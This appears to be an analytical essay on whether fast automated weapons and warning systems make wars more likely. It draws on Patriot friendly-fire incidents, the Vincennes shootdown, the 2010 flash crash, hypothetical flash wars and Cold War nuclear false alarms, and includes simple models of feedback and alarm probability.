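In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado as it returned to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. It showed the aircraft coming straight at the battery, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

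According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft did not answer the IFF query, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly only if it replies, so silence does not prove that it is an enemy.

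The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had also not loaded a simpler set of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the operators had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

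US Central Command's simpler explanation was that the aircraft's IFF equipment had failed and the missile crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its investigation found no negligence, and no one was disciplined. The accident would not have happened without the equipment failure, but the failure would not have killed anyone if the criteria had been narrower or the operators had expected the computer to make mistakes.

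Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that hit it, though nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how pilots already feared Patriot because its radars so often locked on to them. The incident was a small case of inadvertent escalation between two units on the same side, in which the pilot fired first because the radar lock looked like preparation for an attack.

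The third incident occurred despite a new safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before launch, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley explains that the officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher fires as soon as it is ready. The missile flew towards the false target, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, died.

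*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation traced White's death to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The standby arrangement had given people a little more time, but extra time helps only if they understand the machine, and the officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do.

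The Defense Science Board (2005) blamed three wider problems. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft. And Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

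A fairly accurate system can still be dangerous. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Those two aircraft accounted for 18% of its 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. An automatic mode that makes sense during a mass attack can therefore be too risky when few missiles are arriving, even if the software is equally accurate in both cases.

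Ding traces the errors to the 1980s, when the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, began upgrading the software with little input from the soldiers who would operate it. By the time those soldiers could test the software, it was too late to change the basic design. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues for certifying AI weapons before the government awards a contract, because the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service.

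After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the crews launched no more missiles in that war. This was safe largely because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas they were defending. Getting permission to intercept one would often have taken longer than its flight. A missile that gets through can be as deadly as a mistaken shot. In 1991, a Scud killed 28 soldiers at an American barracks in Saudi Arabia after Patriot failed to intercept it because of a software timing error, which grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart.

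### The Vincennes and a misread screen

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had misread largely correct data from the ship's computer. Aegis showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

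The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the incident. The USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and turning sharply to keep its one working gun on them when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator selected the airliner on a console but left the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment pointed at the airfield for about 90 seconds. The equipment received a code that the crew associated with F-14s, probably from a military aircraft on the ground there.

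Once that label had spread through the control room, people interpreted later information to fit it. One sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting. The officer advising the captain passed this on without looking at the screen in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist who advised the inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment", the unconscious distortion of evidence to match what a person expects.

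Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The general who reviewed the findings thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles (about 37 kilometres) away, but waited until it was roughly half that distance away.

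Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The general thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. His reasons were that the aircraft was close, heading for the ship and not answering radio warnings, and that an F-14 could have attacked from the aircraft's actual altitude. The first report of falling altitude came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, which supports Crowe's view that suspicion was already strong.

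Ding again focuses on the system's design, noting that the display did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Ding also discusses a theory that the computer gave the airliner a new track number and the crew kept asking about the old one, which by then belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The official inquiry ruled out one form of track confusion and suggested that the sailor might have misread distance as altitude.

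The inquiry also concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so an automatic ship might have shot down the airliner even sooner if its rules treated every unidentified approaching aircraft as hostile. In both Kuwait and the strait, people lacked the time or the habit to check, though in Kuwait they trusted wrong data and in the strait they overlooked accurate data.

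Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship fired nothing in its own defence. The Navy then stressed to captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Rogers had that instruction and the Stark in mind a year later.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* attributes the shooting to the crew mistaking the jet for a Houthi missile.

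### When interception reduces the pressure to retaliate

The main argument that fast defences stabilise a conflict is that a government has less reason to hit back hard when it has suffered little damage. The best example is Iran's attack on Israel on the night of 13 April 2024. Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles in response to an Israeli air strike that had killed senior Iranian officers in Damascus. Israel's military said that it and its partners, including the United States, Britain, France and Jordan, had intercepted 99% of them. Several ballistic missiles hit an air base, and a young girl was badly hurt, but the attack killed nobody in Israel.

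President Joe Biden reportedly urged the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "take the win". Israel waited until 19 April and then carried out a small strike on an air-defence radar near Isfahan. Iran played down the damage and did not respond. If dozens of warheads had landed on Israeli towns, Israel's leaders would have found it much harder to wait five days or to choose such a limited target.

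The defences were only part of the reason so little got through. American officials estimated that about half the ballistic missiles failed at launch or crashed on the way, so the 99% figure overstates how well the interceptors performed. The drones took hours to arrive, which gave pilots time to hunt them, and days of public threats had given Israel's partners time to prepare. Computers mattered most in the last minutes of a ballistic missile's flight. The speed of those interceptions gave political leaders more time to decide, contrary to the argument that ever-faster decision cycles leave them less.

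The calm ended on 1 October 2024, when Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. It sent no slow drones this time, and more missiles got through than before. Israel's reply on 26 October was much larger and hit air defences and missile factories. This fits the idea that states retaliate more strongly when their defences let more weapons through, although the wider conflict had also grown by then.

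Critics reply that a government may be more willing to attack if it expects its defences to stop most of the retaliation. The events of April 2024 are weak evidence for this, since Israeli officials reportedly had not expected so large a response to the Damascus strike. The Vincennes is a clearer example. In his review, Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser into the Gulf on the grounds that it was the ship best able to handle Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, but he admitted that operating close to a coastal airfield deprived the crew of the long warning Aegis normally provided. Confidence in a fast defence thus helped to put the ship where its crew had less time to think.

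The other objection is that missile defence can make a nuclear first strike more attractive, as the calculation of first-strike incentives showed. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited Safeguard, the system that Patriot's automatic logic came from, to a fraction of its planned size. A Phalanx gun does not create this danger because it protects one ship at very short range. The danger depends on the area a defence covers and the missiles it can stop, so it would remain even if a person approved every interception.

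### Why the errors did not start wars

The Patriot shootings could hardly have started a war, because the victims were allies. They provide good evidence of how often fast systems and their crews make mistakes, but almost none of how an enemy would react. The only remaining case is the Vincennes, which killed Iranian civilians when US and Iranian forces were already fighting.

Iran had strong reasons to avoid a wider war. It had been fighting Iraq for nearly eight years and was losing ground, and American forces had sunk or damaged several of its ships that April. Fifteen days after the shooting, Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shooting hastened that decision by convincing Iranian leaders that the United States would enter the war. Iran took its case to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to compensate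 the victims' families.

Washington also left room for de-escalation, although its early account of the shooting was inaccurate. In a statement the same day, President Ronald Reagan expressed regret and promised an investigation, but called the shooting a proper defensive action (Reagan Library, 1988). Crowe initially said that the airliner had been diving and was outside its normal corridor. The inquiry contradicted both claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. When the Pentagon admitted the errors in August, the White House linked the deaths to an Iran–Iraq war that it hoped was close to settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

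Leys suggests that automation could make such a way out easier, because leaders who want to avoid a war can accept a claim, true or not, that a machine malfunctioned and no one is to blame. But Leys also warns that the victim's government may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway and retaliate to protect its own credibility. In 1988 the Pentagon said that Aegis had worked as designed, so Iran's restraint did not depend on a claim of malfunction.

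The weapons themselves also limited the damage. A ship or battery that fires by mistake can only hit something within range, and its software does not start a second attack on the other country's bases. Governments had days to decide on any further step. This is an advantage of defensive systems, but there is little evidence that it prevents war. The one clear case involved a much weaker opponent that was already looking for a way to end a war. A similar mistake at the start of a crisis between two nuclear powers, with the victim's forces already on alert, would be a far harder test.

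## The 2010 stock market crash and the idea of a flash war

In every case so far, a machine or its crew made a mistake and no opposing machine responded within seconds. Iran Air Flight 655, for example, was unarmed. A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which opposing automated systems do respond to each other, and escalate faster than people can intervene. Because there is no clear military example to study, analysts use one from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, automated trading sent American share prices sharply down and most of the way back up in about half an hour.

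### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff from two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash and published their main findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the results. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that traders use to bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about European debt. In New York time, the crash went as follows:

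1. **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owns. The program aims to account for 9% of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. **Until about 2:45.** High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorb the early sales and then start selling too. Trading volume rises, so the fund's program sells faster.
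3. **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, but end up holding only about 200 more than before. Few other buyers remain.
4. **2:45:28.** The price drops 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The Chicago exchange's computers automatically pause trading for five seconds.
5. **2:45:33.** Trading resumes, and the price rises by about 40 points in three minutes.

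The fund's program contained the clearest feedback loop. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the program responded to rising trading volume by sending more sell orders. High volume normally means there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from computers trading the same contracts back and forth. The fund completed its sale in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of as many contracts had taken more than five hours.

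Another loop caused the last part of the fall. Many traders had placed "stop orders", which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each sale could push the price down far enough to set off the next order. According to the *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), the price fell the final six points in five milliseconds as stop orders sold about 400 contracts.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and researchers still disagree about what set off the crash. But nobody has needed a computer malfunction to explain it. The programs did what their owners intended, and together they produced a result that almost none of the owners wanted. Donohue, who ran CME Group, the exchange's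 owner, noted that no trader in its markets had reported an erroneous trade.

### Where the pause worked and where it failed

The five-second pause came from a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. CME Group (2010) said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the E-mini did stop falling at that moment, which supports its account. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is collapsing, so the pause probably helped more by interrupting the chain of automatic sales than by allowing time for human judgement.

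Individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of them, including those of the consulting firm Accenture, but Donohue believed that orders moved to other exchanges that lacked comparable protections. Accenture's shares, which had cost about $40, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, nearly two and a half minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover.

The whole market also had circuit breakers, but they were never triggered. The Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have halted trading. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In June, regulators approved rules requiring every exchange to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes.

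### From trading programs to weapons

Altmann and Sauer expect a similar pattern if opposing swarms of autonomous weapons meet in a crisis. At close range, a swarm's software would have a split second to respond to signs of an attack, by dodging or firing before it lost the chance. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket's flame could start an exchange of fire.

Suppose two countries each keep a missile-defence battery and a group of armed drones beside a disputed border, with orders to fire only in self-defence. Leys imagines the fighting starting when one battery mistakes the rival's routine air patrol for an incoming missile and shoots. The rival's drones detect the launch and attack the battery. Some automatic weapons can already target the source of incoming fire. The first country's drones respond to the loss of the battery by attacking the rival's drones and the ground station that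 supports them, and the rival's remaining weapons then return fire.

After perhaps 20 seconds, officers in both capitals have accurate records of the other side destroying their equipment. Every weapon after the first has followed its instructions correctly. The first shot was accidental, but the country across the border would find it hard to distinguish from a planned attack.

Neither country could have rehearsed this. Each can test its own weapons, but Paul Scharre, whom Leys quotes, points out that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. An official can therefore approve a weapon after thorough tests and still know little about how it will behave against an unfamiliar one. For the same reason, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) predicts that the first direct clash between military AI systems will happen in a live, high-stakes setting.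 The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* warns that rules emphasising human judgement, such as the Pentagon's directive, may not sufficiently address rapid, uncontrolled escalation by AI systems.

In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre observed that regulators have circuit breakers for markets, while "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons, so their argument does not apply to most wars between a rich country and an insurgent group.

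### A model of feedback

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs formed a simple runaway loop that pushed the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, past $23.6 million on Amazon. Defense One's *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015) describes the two pricing rules. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first seller's. Neither rule is absurd by itself, since one seller wanted a premium and the other wanted to be slightly cheaper. Together, they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each time both programs updated. At that rate, a $100 book reaches $23.6 million in 52 rounds.

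The same arithmetic can describe an exchange of fire. Suppose each response is *r* times as large as the one before, each response takes *c* seconds, and a person steps in after *T* seconds. Then:

size of the exchange when the person intervenes = starting size × r^(T ÷ c)

The exchange grows if *r* is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1. The table shows what happens when a person intervenes after 60 seconds. A faster system responds 60 times before then, and a slower one only six times.

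| Each response compared with the last (*r*) | One-second cycles | Ten-second cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% larger (1.1) | 304 times the starting size | 1.8 times |
| 1% larger (1.01) | 1.8 times | 1.06 times |
| The same size (1) | No change | No change |
| 10% smaller (0.9) | 0.2% of the starting size | 53% |

Depending on the rules of response, a faster system escalates or calms an exchange further before a person can intervene. With *r* at 1.1, the faster system turns a skirmish into a battle before anyone can stop it, while the slower one lets a person step in when it is still a skirmish. With *r* at 0.9, the faster system is safer because the exchange has almost ended by the time the person steps in.

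In the first minute, making each response 1% larger than the last, rather than 10%, limits escalation about as much as making the whole cycle ten times slower. A commander who cannot risk slowing down could therefore make the weapons less aggressive instead.

*r* is hard to control because it depends on both sides and on what their sensors detect. Two governments might order their weapons to match incoming fire, which should keep *r* at 1. But if the sensors on each side count 10 incoming shots as 11, *r* becomes 1.1, and the exchange grows even though both governments ordered restraint. Answering only nine of every ten detected shots would roughly cancel the error, but neither government could be sure this was enough without knowing how badly the other side's sensors miscount.

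The bookselling case also shows that a loop can run away slowly. The price took weeks to reach its peak, and anyone at either firm who looked at the page could have stopped it. How far it rose depended on how many rounds took place before anyone paid attention. A ten-second cycle left unwatched for ten minutes goes through as many responses as a one-second cycle stopped after a minute.

Real fighting would not follow such a smooth curve, because weapons miss, commanders change the rules, and stocks run out. If the exchange starts with one missile and each side has 100, both sides will have fired nearly all their missiles after about 32 responses, so the exchange could not grow to 304 times its starting size. With one-second cycles, the missiles would still be gone in only about half a minute.

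### Markets and battlefields

The comparison with markets usually rests on the pause, but the pause worked only for the E-mini, which traded in one place under one operator. Armed forces are more like the individual shares, which kept trading elsewhere when one exchange slowed down. Halting a drone swarm does not halt the missile batteries, the cyber units or the enemy. Altmann and Sauer argue more broadly that a stock exchange has an authority that can enforce common rules on traders, while international politics has no such authority over states. Rivals could agree on something like a circuit breaker in advance, but without such an agreement, a side that pauses may let the other attack without a response.

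Governments also cannot reverse an attack the way exchanges could reverse a sale of Accenture shares at one cent. They can pay compensation for a destroyed ship, but they cannot bring back its crew.

Market prices also tend to recover, because people can make money by buying a sound company's shares when they become absurdly cheap. In war, neither side has a similar incentive to stop fighting when its opponent is weakened, and it may even see a reason to attack again. Regulators also get far more practice. Altmann and Sauer report that small crashes and interventions happen daily in markets, so regulators can keep adjusting their safeguards. People still dispute whether these safeguards could prevent another large crash.

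In one respect, though, war should be easier to stabilise than a market. As prices fell in 2010, many automated traders reacted to the confusion by withdrawing, which made the crash worse because fewer buyers remained. A drone that withdraws when its data make no sense removes a weapon from the confrontation. Withdrawing when confused is therefore often a good rule for a border patrol, but a poor one for a ship under missile attack, which may sink if it stops defending itself.

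Travel time also slows armed forces, except in cyber operations. A missile flying at 680 metres a second needs about 29 seconds to cross 20 kilometres. If each side waits for the impact before it responds, only two responses fit into a minute, and an exchange with *r* at 1.1 grows by just 21%. But this protection disappears if the weapons respond to the launch instead, which sensors can detect almost at once. Troops, ships and fresh ammunition move more slowly still, so a flash war on land or at sea would probably use up the weapons already in place and then stall.

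Political authorisation is the other check on escalation. Soldiers usually need permission to cross a border or attack a new kind of target. In the border scenario, the exchange could not spread to distant air bases unless somebody had already authorised the machines to attack them. But permissions tend to broaden in a crisis because commanders fear losing their forces while they wait for approval.

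Together, these differences make a long automated war much less likely than a short, violent clash, but they do less to rule out serious harm in the first minute.

### Do leaders or machines escalate?

Some specialists doubt that decision speed has any general effect. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that the term "military AI" covers too many different tools for the technology to affect deterrence in one direction. Speed can make a threat more credible, because a fast punishment is harder to stop. But deterrence also requires reassurance, meaning the opponent must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. If the punishment arrives too quickly for anyone to halt it, the opponent has little reason to believe this. Lonergan leaves the question of what triggers AI-enabled escalation to future research.

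Other sceptics go further and argue that escalation is usually a political choice. AI Frontiers argues that leaders will never hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons, partly because few politicians doubt their own judgement. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power, and China's leaders want military AI to tighten their control over operations. On this view, machines may fight faster, but a person still decides whether a clash becomes a war. Historians regard few wars as truly inadvertent, which supports this view.

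Technology can still encourage war by changing what leaders believe. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often occur when an aggressor believes it can win quickly and relatively easily, often partly because of a new technology. An article in The Insider similarly warns that overconfidence in new weapons can make states more likely to strike first. In these accounts, the danger may arise months before any machine fires, when an official persuades a leader that the war will be short.

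The reply is that leaders' choices depend on the situation they face. A president who learns of a border clash after one damaged drone can apologise, investigate or ignore it. If the same president hears about it a minute later, when 40 soldiers are dead and the missile batteries are burning, those options still exist but are much harder to take. The president made a political choice by allowing the weapons to return fire, but made it before the clash and without knowing about this particular mistake.

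Speed can also affect the decisions that people still make. Though sceptical about machines launching nuclear weapons, AI Frontiers notes that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its frantic early days, and leaders discarded them only after longer discussion. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that even the most autonomous systems mostly work in teams with people, and that automation bias is the main danger. A leader could then make a political decision to escalate because a computer had misidentified an aircraft.

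The sceptics are persuasive about full-scale war, because an invasion takes weeks of orders and preparation, and nobody has shown how an exchange of fire between automated weapons could by itself turn a border clash into one. Their argument is weaker for the clash itself, because no president approves individual shots by a drone or a missile battery. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, Iran's leaders had days to decide how to respond. The flash-war argument matters most where an automated exchange would do serious damage before leaders could make that first decision.

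### The record so far

No case of a flash war is publicly known. Leys knew of none in 2020, and in June 2026 AI Frontiers still treated direct clashes between opposing military AI systems as a future development.

Autonomous attacks, however, have already happened. Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026) describes a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which drones flew beyond their operators' control and used AI to find their targets. Their developers had trained them to recognise fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone misjudged its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Moffett calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

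That was a deadly failure of an autonomous weapon, but it was not a flash war. Moffett reports no opposing machine that responded to the drones, and Russia had chosen to attack a city in a war already more than four years old. An automated spiral would also be hard to recognise in such a war, because both sides already fire at each other every day.

A flash war needs two automated forces close together, each with permission to fire and with leaders who would rather avoid a fight. Few crises, if any, have yet met all of those conditions, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

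## Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

No flash war has happened, but nuclear warning systems have given false warnings of attack many times. The best-documented cases date from the Cold War, when American and Soviet officers had minutes to decide whether a computer's warning was real. These cases are the best available evidence on whether faster processing makes a mistaken nuclear launch more or less likely.

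### From the sensor to the president

In a missile warning system, sensors detect a possible missile, computers combine the data and send them to command posts, and officers there judge what the data mean. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how this worked in the United States. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile once it had climbed into view. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, a bright reflection that fools a satellite should not fool a radar.

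The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters, which sent its analysis to three other command posts. Officers could hold three kinds of conference call. A missile display conference let duty officers discuss an unclear detection. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

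Unclear detections were routine. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, or about two a week, and another 3,703 about other events. Only four incidents in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of such an attack, and the older northern radars could give about 15. The radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines near the American coast.

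On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land in the sea off Oregon. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, joined the conference call at 4 a.m. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Odom (1979) recalls wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but decided against it because no other radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

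Odom noted that the White House could have put the president on the line instantly, but the president would have had only uncertain data. Faster communications would not have helped, because the president would have needed data from another radar.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The purpose is to use missiles in silos before the attack can destroy them. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

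The terms overlap, and some planners use "launch under attack" to mean a launch that requires stronger evidence. Bruce Blair, a nuclear scholar and former missile launch officer, thought that even this option weakened American safeguards once it entered war plans in the late 1970s. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, the earlier safeguards had included confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

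Launch on warning means a sensor error could start a nuclear war, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. It also limits the time for every check, so an officer who wants to wait for radar confirmation may have to advise the president before the radar can detect any missiles.

### The alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. A test scenario had entered the live warning computers, which automatically passed the warning to other command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. Nothing on the screens identified it as a test, so NORAD's staff followed the procedures for a real attack.

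Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a memo, which *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) recommended sending to President Jimmy Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. They received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display.

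A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, by Brown's account. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says instead that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had better access to the facts but also had a reason to reassure the president.

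Later accounts may have confused this alarm with one on 3 June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines. In one story, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack, then rang back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980. June is more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and a faulty 46-cent chip caused it by replacing zeros with 2s in messages about the number of missiles, which would explain the figure of 2,200.

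The June alarm also showed that warnings on several screens can come from a single source. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon both received reports of missiles, but all the reports came through the same NORAD equipment. Officers became suspicious because the sensors showed no missiles, the reported numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers.

Before June, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert bomber crews at any sign of an attack. Hart and Goldwater report that new instructions, issued in response to a false alarm, required the officer under most conditions to first compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors. The senators also worried about the opposite mistake, and asked whether officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

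Investigators never fully explained the November failure. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests failed to reproduce it. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate site so it no longer had to test software on the live system.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked whether Soviet warning systems might detect an American alert and set off a Soviet one. A US official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Alerts setting each other off in this way would be a slower version of the feedback in a flash war, with each side mistaking the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

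### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker near Moscow. A Soviet satellite system called Oko had reported the launch of an American missile, and within minutes it reported four more. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of confidence, and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike".

Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, was responsible for reporting an attack to his superiors. DePastino describes a chain from Petrov through headquarters and the general staff to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who could approve retaliation. The alarm came at a bad time, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner only three weeks earlier (Physics Today, *Nuclear false alarm*, 2016).

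Petrov had much less to check the warning against than the Americans did in 1979. Soviet radars could detect a missile only once it rose above the horizon. If they gave about as much warning as the northern American radars, they would have detected nothing until about halfway through the missiles' half-hour flight. Until then, Petrov had to rely on judgement. He distrusted the satellite system, which the Soviet military had rushed into service, and he later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, but decided to treat the warning as false.

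Petrov did not report an attack, but accounts differ on what he told his superiors. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* says he reported a malfunction, while an account published by the National Security Archive says he decided not to notify them of the warning. The satellite had misidentified sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a missile launch, and the software meant to filter out such reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL.

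The Americans in 1979 and Petrov in 1983 correctly judged that their warnings were false. The 1979 case is more reassuring because the Americans could check the warning against working satellites and radars. Petrov relied partly on an untested assumption about how the United States would attack, and another officer on the same shift might have believed the warning.

### How much one alarm should count

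The probability that an alarm is real depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on the quality of the sensor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack at any one check is one in a million. The system detects 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks.

In 100 million checks, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means about a 1% chance of an attack.

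Now add another system that is just as accurate but fails for unrelated reasons. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about one of the 10,000 false ones. When both systems report an attack, there is about a 99% chance that it is real. In general:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

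| Illustrative case | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% |
| One alarm, from a system with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| One alarm, while another independent system shows nothing | 0.01% |
| Alarms from two independent systems | 99% |
| Alarms from two systems, when 1% of the first system's false alarms come from a fault they share | 49% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when the chance of attack was already one in 1,000 | 91% |

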